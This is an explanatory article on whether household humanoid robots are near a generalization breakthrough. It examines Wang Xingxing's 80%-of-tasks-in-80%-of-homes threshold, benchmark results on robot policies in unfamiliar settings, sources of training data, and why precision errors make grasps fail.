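Even a humanoid that saves labour has to compete with other machines. Factories have used robot arms for decades. An arm bolted to the floor doesn't need legs, a battery or balance control, and where parts always arrive in the same position, it can repeat a movement quickly and precisely all day. In the home, a robot vacuum cleaner already cleans floors for a small fraction of a humanoid's price.

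Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, says in *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026) that robots do not yet have a general cost advantage over human labour. He adds that humanoids, four-legged robots, wheeled robots and robot arms each have their own advantages in cost and efficiency, and that the industry should consider more rationally which type suits which job.

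Unitree's experience with robot dogs supports him. In the March 2026 draft of its prospectus (English translation by saranormous), the company says that four-legged robots can carry more than humanoids, balance better, are easier to control and maintain, and have reached commercial use sooner. They already inspect power equipment and help fire crews. Several of the robots now entering factories as "humanoids" have wheels instead of legs, including AgiBot's A2-W and the S1, which the Chinese maker Galbot launched in January 2026 for heavy loads.

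The usual argument for humanoid robots is that factories and homes are built for people, so a machine with legs and hands could climb the stairs, use the same tools and move from one job to another, where a conventional robot arm would need a new installation. This is a good argument if the robot can learn a new job quickly, but it is much weaker if each job takes weeks of preparation, because the owner pays for a flexible body but keeps it at one workstation, where a simpler machine could often do the same work.

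## What would count as the breakthrough Wang describes?

A humanoid's legs and hands would be worth their price if one machine could do many jobs in places it had never seen. Wang's threshold for that ability is completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings. A threshold is useful because without one any company could declare the breakthrough whenever it liked, but Wang left several things open that would have to be settled before anyone could test a robot against his.

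### Which tasks, where, and how fast?

In NetEase's transcript, Wang gives two different versions of the rule in a row. In the first, a robot does about 80% of the tasks in any unfamiliar environment or home. In the second, it has to complete about 80% of tasks smoothly, on a voice or text instruction, but in only 80% of unfamiliar settings, so it may fail completely in one home out of five. Wu and colleagues report the stricter version and add that the robot works autonomously and the tasks are everyday ones.

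"Autonomously" presumably rules out a remote operator who takes over when the hand gets stuck. It is less clear whether it also rules out hints from an owner, such as "a bit further left", since the test allows spoken instructions. If hints count as instructions, a robot with limited ability could complete many chores with a patient owner's guidance.

"Everyday" still doesn't specify which tasks count. In September, Unitree's founder gave the example of a robot that is brought into an unfamiliar home, told to tidy the room, and does so without any training beforehand. That one request may involve dozens of objects. Failures compound across steps, as they do in a factory, so a robot that succeeds 80% of the time on steps like "put the cup in the sink" would finish a ten-step tidy-up only about 11% of the time.

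The difficulty of the tasks can change the result just as much, so whoever chooses the chores could largely decide whether a robot passes. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on robots at 124 real sites and had people rate the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10. The systems succeeded in 31% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, but in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

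The word "unfamiliar" is also vague. A new flat with the same layout and furniture as the flats in the training data is unfamiliar, but much less so than an old farmhouse.

Wang also set no time limit, although he admits that his own robots are slow. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest in which AI systems steer a simulated robot through household chores, does. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), a robot gets 1.5 times the average time people took to do the same chore by remote control, down from twice that average in the 2025 contest. Some such limit is necessary because otherwise a robot could spend hours on the medicine box and still pass.

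### What does "80% of tasks" mean?

The phrase could mean that a robot can do 40 chores out of 50, or that it has an 80% chance of success each time it attempts any chore. An owner would soon learn which ten chores the first robot can't do and could rely on it for the rest, but couldn't fully rely on the second robot for any chore.

The two readings can give very different results. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, describes a system that attempted each of the 100 BEHAVIOR chores ten times. It completed 88 of the chores at least once, which looks like a pass, but only 45.4% of its attempts succeeded. This gap is unsurprising, because a robot with a 20% chance of completing a chore on each try has an 89% chance of completing it at least once in ten tries.

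The system that came second in the 2026 contest completed about 41% of its attempts, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). When the team counted only the best result from its past runs for each version of each chore, the figure rose to 79.5%, almost exactly Wang's 80%. The team rightly calls this an optimistic upper bound, but a company could advertise the same number.

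Counting partial success can also make a robot look more capable than it is. BEHAVIOR gives credit for each goal a robot achieves, so a robot that puts away three plates out of four gets partial credit. The 2026 winner earned 68% of the available credit but finished only 48% of the chores. Wang spoke of completing tasks, so 48% is the figure to compare with his.

### A hundred homes and fifty chores

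Suppose a robot visits 100 unfamiliar homes and attempts the same 50 chores once in each, for 5,000 attempts in total. Taken literally, Wang's rule requires it to complete at least 40 of the 50 chores in each of at least 80 homes. That guarantees only 80 × 40 = 3,200 successes, or 64%, because the robot could fail every chore in the other 20 homes. If the tester pools all the attempts instead, the robot needs 4,000 successes to reach 80%, no matter which homes they come from.

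A robot can pass on either reading and fail on the other, as these invented results show:

| Result | Homes with at least 40 chores done | Overall success | Passes home by home? | Passes when pooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chores in 80 homes, none in 20 | 80 | 64% | Yes | No |
| 50 chores in 79 homes, 39 in 21 | 79 | 95% | No | Yes |
| 50 chores in 10 homes, 39 in 90 | 10 | 80% | No | Yes |

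The second robot is plainly better than the first but fails the literal test by one home, a defect of any rule with a sharp cut-off. Still, a buyer can learn from a home-by-home count how likely the robot is to be any good in her own home, which a pooled average would hide. It would be sensible to publish both figures.

Suppose the robot has passed, with an 80% chance of success at each chore, and its owner asks for 20 chores a day. It will fail at four a day on average. If the failures are independent, it will get through a whole day without one about four times a year. At 99% reliability, it would fail once every five days on average, and at 99.9%, once every 50 days.

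Whether four failures a day are tolerable depends on how much work they make for her. If the robot leaves those four chores undone, she still benefits from the other 16. But if clearing up after each failure takes as long as four successes save, she gains nothing, just as on the factory line.

### How many trials would it take?

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that telling a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 attempts by each robot. That number gives a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. The same calculation for success rates of 70% and 80% gives about 294 attempts each.

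Checking one robot against a fixed mark of 70% takes fewer. If its true rate is 80%, the number of attempts needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 150,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

However, 150 attempts in one kitchen reveal little about other kitchens. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that testing a robot on more objects strengthens a claim about unseen objects, but repeating attempts on the same objects doesn't. By the same reasoning, a tester would need about 150 homes to show that a robot passes in 80% of homes rather than 70%.

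Luck also affects the result within each home. A robot with an 80% chance of completing each chore would complete at least 40 of 50 in only about 58% of homes, so it would fail the literal test. To reach 40 in 80 of 100 homes, it would need a true success rate of a little over 83%.

Testing a very reliable robot could take much less time. *Physical AI* gives the example of 20 successes in 20 attempts, which would put the true success rate above 83% with 95% confidence if the attempts are independent. Testing is slow mainly for robots close to the threshold, and the first robots claimed to have passed will probably be among them.

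### Two rival criteria

Two other founders gave criteria at the conference on the same day, and Wu and colleagues reported both. Wang He of Galbot, who expects the breakthrough in 2028, requires a success rate of 70% to 80% on tasks the robot has never trained for. The tasks must be ones people can do without special learning, which would include fetching a medicine box but not repairing a watch. He also requires that someone without technical skills can then train the robot, with very little effort, to succeed at a high rate in their own surroundings.

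Gao Jiyang runs Galaxea, which makes the robot that BEHAVIOR simulates. He named three measures but no threshold:

- Speed. He said robots now work at about 70% to 80% of human efficiency, which is well above the half speed reported for UBTech's factory robots.
- Precision. Robots can handle work that allows errors of centimetres, but not yet work that requires accuracy to the millimetre.
- The cost of teaching a new task, which he compared to training a new employee. A long task takes about ten hours of extra training, and he hoped the industry would cut this to one hour in 2027.

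The three men would disagree about some robots. A robot that took half an hour to fetch the medicine box could pass Wang Xingxing's test but would do badly on Gao's first measure. Gao would have reason to be impressed by a robot that was useless on arrival but could then learn any chore in an hour, though it would fail the other two men's tests.

Gao's measures suit a factory, where ten hours of training is short compared with the months a robot will spend repeating the task. At the same rate, a home with 50 chores would require 500 hours. Wang He's criterion seems the best of the three for a household buyer, because it includes a way to get from 80% to a level she could rely on. But that most useful part is also the vaguest, since he did not say what success rate counts as "high" or how much training counts as very little.

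### Would a robot that passed be a product?

ChatGPT made plenty of mistakes, but people used it anyway. They could usually read a bad answer, ignore it and ask again in a few seconds. Chatbots can do serious harm too, for example when someone follows bad medical advice, but a person normally decides whether to act on the answer. A robot acts without that check, and may have broken a glass before its owner notices the mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the idea of a ChatGPT moment does not transfer easily to robots because they are so complex, but the damage their mistakes can do is probably a bigger reason.

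Nguyen and colleagues let their staff stop any attempt that might damage the robot or the objects around it. They stopped testing one AI model on a drawer after one trial, and another on a microwave after nine. Each model had trained on 100 demonstrations of its task. An owner in the next room might not have stopped the robot in time.

A robot could pass Wang's test and still be unfit to sell, because a success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Four failures a day come to 1,460 a year. If one failure in 100 broke something, each robot would break about 15 things a year. If one in 100,000 injured somebody, 10,000 such robots would cause about 146 injuries a year. Both proportions are invented for illustration.

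A robot that passes the test might also be a good product. If it stops and asks for help when it is unsure, it could fail 20% of the time and hardly ever break anything. Owners could also limit a clumsy robot to chores where mistakes do little harm, such as picking clothes up off the floor. People already put up with robot vacuum cleaners that get stuck under the sofa. Passing the test would probably be enough for a robot that folds laundry, but not for one that hands out medicine.

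Regulators could set separate limits on dangerous failures. In July, China Daily (2026) reported that Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the Chinese industry ministry's technical committee on humanoid standards, saw a critical lack of product standards. His deputy, Jiang Lei, expected the first batch of standards by the end of the year.

### The closest existing tests

BEHAVIOR's tasks come close to the kind of work in Wang's test. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) describes 100 full-length household tasks that combine planning, moving around a house and using both hands. But the tasks take place in only seven simulated houses, and entrants received 200 demonstrations of each task. Some entries don't use language. The main model built by Larchenko and colleagues, who came ninth, identifies each task by a learned code instead of a written instruction, so users can't ask it to do a task outside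 the original 100.

*RoboCasa365* (2026) offers far more variety, with 365 everyday tasks and 2,500 kitchen scenes. But these are also simulated, and they don't cover the other rooms of a home.

Tests on physical robots avoid the doubts about simulation. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions compared AI models on real robot arms in more than 600 paired trials. In September and October 2026, RoboColosseum extended this approach to offices, libraries, food courts, factories and homes. In its open track, an evaluator makes up a task using whatever objects are nearby and types an instruction. Two AI models then attempt the task in turn, without any training for it. This is the closest test so far to what Wang described, and no model scored above 13% in any task category.

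It still falls short of his test. The open-track rankings that Nguyen and colleagues report are for robot arms rather than humanoids, and evaluators chose tasks they considered feasible, which may not be the ones an owner would ask for. The 5,699 comparisons average about 46 per site, but they were spread over eight models, so each model made only 11 or 12 attempts at an average site. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error for ten attempts at roughly 19 to 30 percentage points, far too wide to show whether a robot reached 80% in a particular home.

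A proper version of Wang's test would be feasible. Under BEHAVIOR's time limits, which average just under nine minutes a chore, 5,000 attempts would take at most about 730 hours of robot time, plus the work of resetting each room. Nguyen and colleagues have pledged 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners.

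## Why does a robot that works in one room fail in another?

Wang told the conference that a robot's success rate can approach 100% in a fixed setting but drops steeply when the objects or surroundings change. He had made the same point on Chinese state television in July, comparing such robots to people with impressive degrees and no practical ability, according to *王兴兴：5到10年机器人走进家庭 从“能动”到“能想”的挑战* (2026).

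Experiments from 2025 support his description, some of them strongly. Since then, models trained in many different places have done much better than it suggests, but not well enough to pass his 80% test.

### What a policy learns from one room

Suppose an engineer steers a robot through picking up the medicine box 200 times. The camera and lamp never move, and the box always lies within a few centimetres of the same spot.

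Several rules would reproduce the recorded movements about equally well. The policy could find the box and reach for it. It could reach for the spot where the box usually lies, whether or not the box is there. Or it could link a blue patch in a certain part of the picture directly to a certain arm position. Each rule would succeed nearly every time in the original room, so nothing in the training favours the one that would also work elsewhere. For the same reason, you can't tell from a high success rate in that room which rule the policy has learned.

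A small change in camera angle can make a robot fail. If a camera one metre from the box turns by five degrees, the box shifts in the picture by the equivalent of about nine centimetres. A policy that finds the box by the position of a blue patch in the picture will then miss it by roughly that much.

This may also fill the gap in Wang's explanation that imprecise cameras and motors cause the failures. If a policy has learned to correct for their errors using cues that exist only in one room, the corrections will fail when the cues change.

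### Moving the camera

Many researchers compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual LIBERO test repeats the training tasks, with the objects moved by amounts too small to notice. A model can therefore score above 90% by learning where things usually are.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten models that did well on LIBERO, changing one kind of test condition at a time. The table gives the average success rate of all ten, calculated from the paper's results, and the rates for two of the models. π0 is a VLA from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, and OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of a freely available VLA.

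| What changed | Average of ten models (%) | π0 (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Background textures | 67.5 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Layout of the objects | 60.9 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Blur and other image noise | 50.8 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Starting position of the arm | 30.5 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
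| Camera position or angle | 28.5 | 15.8 | 59.7 |

The two rows with the worst results are for changes a person would hardly notice. A person can still pick up a bottle with her head tilted or her hand starting a little further to the left.

OpenVLA-OFT coped better with a moved camera partly because it also had a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the hand and so keeps the same view of the gripper. A version without the wrist camera fell to 16.8%.

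The fairly mild drop for reworded instructions is misleading. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task. Presumably each scene in the training data came with only one task, so a policy could do it without using the instruction.

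### Reaching for a bottle that isn't there

Zhou and colleagues published even worse results in the same month. They tested three VLAs, with 50 attempts at each task. All three scored above 90% on standard LIBERO, but when the team moved the objects or slightly altered the task, the scores mostly fell to zero.

The individual failures are more revealing than the scores. When the team took away a bottle of salad dressing, the robot reached for where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". Another model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

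These are the failures to expect from a policy that has learned a place and a movement instead of a task.

Several of the models tested by Fei and colleagues handled added clutter well but did much worse when the target itself moved. The team counted both as layout changes, so the 61% average success rate across all the models in that category only seems to conflict with the other results on moved objects.

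Some models were already less brittle in 2025. On one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while π0 and OpenVLA never did. Physical Intelligence had trained π0.5, the successor to π0, on more varied data.

### What has improved since

Researchers have since fixed part of the camera problem. In August 2026, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* described a VLA trained with the camera in its usual place. The VLA succeeded in 91.1% of attempts with the camera there and 16.8% with the camera moved. The researchers then re-rendered the training scenes from other viewpoints and trained the VLA to choose the same movement from each view of the same moment. Its success rate with a moved camera rose to 87.2%, and its success rate with the camera in its usual place did not fall.

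This is good evidence that the lack of varied viewpoints caused most of the failure, because the tasks and the robot stayed the same. But the researchers knew in advance that the test would move the camera, while nobody can list everything that will differ in a stranger's kitchen.

The best overall scores on LIBERO-Plus have also risen a great deal. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% for a new model across all seven kinds of change, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. The new model succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started from a different position. The same change had reduced π0's success rate to 6.6% a year earlier.

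However, it scored only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The layout score is slightly below the average for the ten 2025 models. That is discouraging for household robots, since people's belongings are always in different places.

A model that does well after some practice in one simulator may also fail completely in another. *MESA* (November 2026) tested three of Physical Intelligence's models, which had learned from recordings of real robot arms, in a new simulated setting without letting them train there. π0.5 did best and completed 1.77% of the steps within tasks. The researchers caution that such low scores are little evidence of how the models would do on real robots, because the simulation itself may be causing the failures.

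### From one laboratory to seven

Tests on real robots avoid this problem, though they are slower and harder to control. In RoboArena, Atreya and colleagues let evaluators move their robot arms to new places and invent tasks there. The evaluators didn't know which of seven policies they were running. The team used 4,284 runs to rank the policies, then compared that ranking with one from the usual kind of test, a fixed set of 17 tasks in a few settings.

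The usual test did not reliably predict how the policies ranked across the wider range of places. So a good result in one laboratory may not show which of two models will do better in another, let alone how well either will do.

RoboArena can't show why a policy failed, because the evaluators changed the room, the light, the objects and the task at once. Its results date from June 2025. Newer models still scored poorly when RoboColosseum later tested them at far more sites.

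### In homes the robot had never seen

The best early evidence that robots can work in unfamiliar rooms came from Physical Intelligence in April 2025. The company trained its π0.5 model partly on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in around 100 homes. It then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data by having them put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer.

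The chores lasted about two to five minutes, and the company ran ten trials of each. *π0.5* (2025) reports that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes. But the scores measured the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. Physical Intelligence also acknowledged that the model did not always succeed on the first attempt.

A comparison in mock homes is more informative. The company trained one version of the model on recordings from 104 other locations, and another on recordings from the test homes. The two did about equally well, so for these few chores, training in the test homes gave the robot little advantage.

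In April 2026, the company tried tasks that were missing from the training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, though the company had collected no demonstrations of this. The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The staff then searched the training data for anything similar and found two recordings of robots closing an air fryer, along with some material from a public collection.

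The new model also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the laundry recordings came from a smaller robot. It succeeded about as often as experienced human operators who were trying the task on the heavy arms for the first time. Across the company's tests, success rates were often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

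That is a real drop, but it is much smaller than π0's fall from 94% to 16% when somebody moved the camera. Wang's claim is therefore accurate for a policy trained in one place, such as the meeting-room model he showed in his speech, but too pessimistic for one trained in a hundred places.

However, the company tested its own models on tasks it chose, and its customers will probably still need to train them. When Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, it invited them to upload data and fine-tune the models for their own robots.

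### A general-purpose model at the controls

A policy trained without demonstrations can't have memorized where the bottle stands in them. In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose AI model, control a simulated two-armed robot with no extra training on robots (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*). The model received camera images and readings from the arms, and chose where each hand should go next. Ordinary software worked out how to move the joints.

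They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks that Chen, Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. Twelve of the tasks test generalization, with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 30.5% of attempts at these twelve tasks, and the best of 40 publicly listed robot policies succeeded in 17.0%.

On tasks that required precision, the order was reversed, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 4% of the time while the best robot policy succeeded 20.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was good at tasks that depend on understanding, such as arranging digits into the largest possible number (60%, against 4.7% for the best robot policy). But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, against 78.7% for the best robot policy, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

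This suggests that knowing what to do in an unfamiliar scene is largely separate from moving accurately enough to do it, and that a model can learn what to do without any robot data. It fits Wang's remark that robots get the general direction right and then fail in the last few centimetres.

The comparison was not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, but not the robot policies, a written description of each task and how it would be scored. Other general-purpose models did very badly, and the slightly older GPT-5.5 succeeded in under 1% of attempts. These models are also slow. In the MESA tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, a related model, typically took 13 times as long to decide on its movements as the simulated robot took to make them.

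Specialized policies have already regained the lead on one kind of generalization, controlling unfamiliar robot bodies. *OmniAct* (November 2026) tested a policy on simulated robots it had never controlled. The policy succeeded in 64.7% of attempts, compared with 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on the same kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra tried different solutions after each failure but did not catch up, even with twice as many steps.

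### Where the data comes from

If training in many places is the remedy, developers need recordings from many places. Wang named internet data, recordings of people, and data from real robots as sources. A robot can learn something about the medicine box from each.

Pictures and text from the internet are plentiful and cheap, but they reveal almost nothing about how hard to grip the box.

Videos of people come closer. A person wearing a camera can record herself opening dozens of boxes at home in an afternoon, without a robot. But her fingers work differently from a gripper, and her view differs from that of the robot's cameras, so the model has to translate what the video shows into movements the robot can make.

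Data from real robots needs no conversion, because it records the robot's exact motor movements and camera images. It is scarce because somebody usually has to steer the robot the whole time. One operator working eight hours a day would need well over a year of working days to collect the 2,500 hours behind Unitree's WLA-1.0. Text, by contrast, accumulated online for decades because people wrote it for their own reasons.

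The robots are also expensive. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (Felix and Yanase, 2026) reports that research robots designed to be cheap cost $18,000 to $32,000, and some commercial models cost more than $200,000. Most recording therefore happens in a few well-funded companies and laboratories, where the rooms and objects tend to be similar.

Simulation can produce unlimited practice, but people have to design the variety in it. Developers combine simulation with other data sources. 网易智能 reports that Unitree collects some of its own data and works with outside companies to gather more.

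### More homes or more hours?

A company with money for another thousand hours of recordings could make them all in one home or spread them over a hundred. An experiment by the π0.5 team suggests that spreading them out works better. The team trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of training examples the same. Performance on four household chores generally improved as the number of locations rose, and this improvement must have come from the variety of the data, not the amount.

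The robots also got better at picking up an object when somebody named it, but they improved more slowly with kinds of object missing from the training data. Data from a hundred kitchens would include many mugs but perhaps only one egg slicer.

Recordings from other types of robot also helped. The wheeled robots did significantly worse when the team left out either the data from stationary arms in homes or the data from various robots in laboratories. A recording made on one company's robot may therefore be of some use to another's.

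Physical Intelligence found the same pattern with π0.7. Removing the fifth of the data with the greatest variety of tasks hurt the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

These experiments cover only a few chores and about a hundred places, so they don't show how many homes would be enough. The improvement might continue steadily up to ten thousand homes, or it might flatten out while the robots are still too unreliable to sell.

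### Will scale be enough?

Optimists point to language models, which acquired new abilities as developers trained larger models on more text. They see the air fryer as an early sign that robots can do the same, because the model combined small pieces of experience into a skill that nobody had taught it. Physical Intelligence also reported in December 2025 that the ability to learn from videos of people emerged as its models grew. If that continues, developers could use far more of the cheap data.

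Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known doubter. In the journal *Science Robotics* in August 2025, he described a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. A person would need about that long to read all the text used to train a large language model.

Reading nonstop for 100,000 years amounts to about 876 million hours. If 10,000 robots each recorded eight hours a day, they would need about 30 years to record that many hours, and 100,000 robots would need about three.

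One objection to the 100,000-year figure is that an hour of robot data need not be worth the same as an hour of reading. A VLA starts from a model that has already learned from the internet what a kitchen is, so it needs robot data mainly to learn how to move. The π0.5 robots did useful chores in unfamiliar homes after training on the other material and about 400 hours of recordings from robots of their own type, which is less than 17 days. That result would be hard to explain if robots needed anything like 100,000 years of data.

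But dishes and laundry are among the easier chores. Goldberg could fairly answer that the missing data would matter when a robot has to go beyond putting cups in a sink and handle any object in any home.

He proposes combining learning with conventional engineering so that robots become useful enough to sell before they can do everything. They would then collect data as they worked, which would narrow the gap. The plan is sensible, and companies such as UBTech are already following a version of it, but the data would mostly cover tasks the robots already do, such as moving boxes in a warehouse.

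Felix and Yanase make this objection most strongly. They argue that more recordings from the same few teams make a robot more reliable at what it already does but do little to prepare it for situations those teams never thought of. In their view, only new contributors with different homes and problems can supply recordings of those situations. Their start-up is developing a cheap robot for such contributors, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though they present it as a hypothesis to test. The experiments on π0.5 and π0.7 support its main premise.

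The dispute is partly about what to scale up. There is strong evidence that more varied data helps, but only weak evidence that volume alone will get robots to work in new rooms. An industry that pays for recordings by the hour may be buying too many that are alike.

Wang has allowed that data may stay scarce. In the July interview, he said that robots would have to gather their own data or developers would have to redesign the models to need less.

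### VLAs or world models?

The debate over model design is about how to get more out of the available data. Wang told the conference that the two main schools were VLAs and world models, and that people were discussing world models most in 2026.

The argument for world models is that video shows how things move. To predict video, a model has to learn, in some form, that a pushed box slides and a dropped cup falls. It can learn this from footage of any home, with no record of motor commands. A VLA starts mainly from pictures and text, which are better for learning what things are called than how they move. By this argument, a world model should make fewer mistakes when the medicine box is in a new place, because the box still moves the same way there.

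But a world model can be wrong. If it predicts that the gripper will close around the box when it would actually knock the box over, the robot will choose a bad movement. Predicting video also takes a lot of computing, which makes it harder for the robot to react in time.

So far the results are close. *ΔWAM* introduces a world action model, which predicts both what will happen and what the robot should do. It beat π0.5, a VLA, by only 2.1 percentage points overall. It did much better than its rivals when the arm started from a different position, but 14.9 points worse than the best of them when the camera moved. If world models understood space better, one might have expected them to do best when the camera moved.

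Results on RoboDojo don't clearly favour either approach. On its generalization tasks, a world action model called OpenWAM-α succeeded in 14.8% of attempts and GalaxeaVLA in 12.8%. Both did worse than the best listed policy, which succeeded in 17.0%, and far worse than GPT-6 Astra, which uses neither approach.

Differences in training data make such comparisons hard to interpret. *La-JEPA* (November 2026) describes small policies that predict a compressed summary of the future instead of full video. One of them beat all but four rival systems on a set of randomized scenes. But those four had trained on extra robot data that included some of the same variation, so their advantage may have come mostly from that data rather than their design.

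The two approaches are also merging. π0.7 is a VLA, but it can use a small world model to generate an image of what the scene should look like at the end of the next step. The VLA then moves the arms to match the image.

Unitree could run a fairer comparison with the two models it has already published. UnifoLM-WMA-0 has a world model that can either generate practice data or help a policy choose its next movement, while UnifoLM-VLA-0 is a VLA. To find out which design generalizes better, Unitree could train both on the same recordings from the same robots, then test them in a few dozen meeting rooms that don't appear in the training data.

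## Why do robots go wrong in the last few centimetres?

A robot can choose the right action in a new room and still carry it out badly, as GPT-6 Astra did when it knocked over its own tower of blocks. In NetEase's transcript, Wang calls such failures in the last few centimetres the biggest bottleneck in his field.

He blamed poor input-output alignment, meaning that the model's perceptions and commands do not match the real world. "Alignment" here does not mean aligning AI with human values.

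### One grasp, step by step

Suppose the medicine box is 60 cm from the robot's camera and the grasp works if the hand arrives within 5 mm either side of the right spot.

The robot first has to convert a position in the picture into a position in the room. This conversion depends on the camera's position and angle, which engineers measure in advance by calibration. If someone later knocks the camera by half a degree, the robot's estimate of where the box is will be off by about 5 mm.

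Distance is harder to judge. An ordinary camera doesn't measure it, so the policy has to infer it from cues such as apparent size, but a box a centimetre closer looks less than 2% bigger. Depth cameras measure distance, but they are often unreliable on glass and shiny packaging.

The arm adds more error when it moves. Its gears have a little play, so a motor can turn slightly before the joint follows. Half a degree of play at the shoulder shifts a hand at the end of a 60 cm arm by another 5 mm. Tools add to the error. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence robot that holds an electric screwdriver 10 cm from its tip. If the hand tilts by one degree, the tip moves almost 2 mm, and the screw's thread is only 3 mm across.

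The picture also goes out of date while the robot moves. Most policies output a chunk of movements at a time, and the robot carries out part of it before the policy uses a new picture. In Xu and colleagues' example, that part lasts 0.4 seconds. At 10 cm a second, a hand moves 4 cm in that time, so it could cross all of Wang's "last few centimetres" before the policy uses a new picture.

Acting on older pictures often helps. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that policies trained on human demonstrations did better when they didn't use the newest picture for every movement. One reason is that people react with a delay, so each recorded movement fits what the person saw a moment earlier. Acting on an older picture probably does the most harm when something unexpected happens, such as the box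 starting to slide.

Finally, the hand blocks the camera's view of where the fingers touch the box, just when accuracy matters most. A wrist camera gives a closer view, but the fingers can block that too. If the box slips, the robot may not detect it until the box falls.

### Why a small error causes a sharp drop

These errors partly cancel, but their combined spread is still larger than that of any single error. Suppose calibration, depth and joint play each contribute an independent error with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 mm. The robot would succeed about 90% of the time with only one of these errors, but all three together have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 5.2 mm, which lowers the success rate to about 66%.

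The table shows how success depends on the total error when the tolerance is 5 mm either side. It assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the right spot. In the last column, the hand has to be accurate both left to right and front to back.

| Standard deviation of the error | Success, one direction | Success, two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 mm | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
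| 2.5 mm | 95% | 91% |
| 5 mm | 68% | 47% |
| 10 mm | 38% | 15% |

When the error doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 mm, the robot's success rate in one direction falls by less than five percentage points, which its makers might not notice. When the error doubles again to 5 mm, the rate falls by 27 points. A robot can therefore seem reliable until its errors approach the tolerance, then quickly get much worse.

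In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to about 1 to 3 cm. That is accurate enough to fold towels, but not to plug in a charger.

A constant error can reduce success more than a random one. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2.5 mm, 95% of grasps succeed. If a knocked camera also shifts every grasp by 5 mm, success drops to 50%, and a 7.5 mm shift reduces it to 16%.

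A policy trained in one room may have learned to correct for a constant error, and that correction can cause errors once the camera moves. But poor alignment can't explain the robots that reached for a bottle that wasn't there, because a more accurate hand would still have reached for it.

### How mistakes build up

A grasp is usually one step of a longer job, and failures compound at home as they do in a factory. If one failure spoils a 50-step job, a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes the job about 61% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time finishes about 95% of the time.

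This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a slightly bad step often makes the next one harder. In *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), a robot had to pick up a connector and push it into a port with 1 mm of clearance. Small differences in the pickup left the arm and the connector in positions outside the initial training data, which affected the insertion.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how many mistakes a policy that imitates a person can make. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the person also encountered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates their result that the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε.

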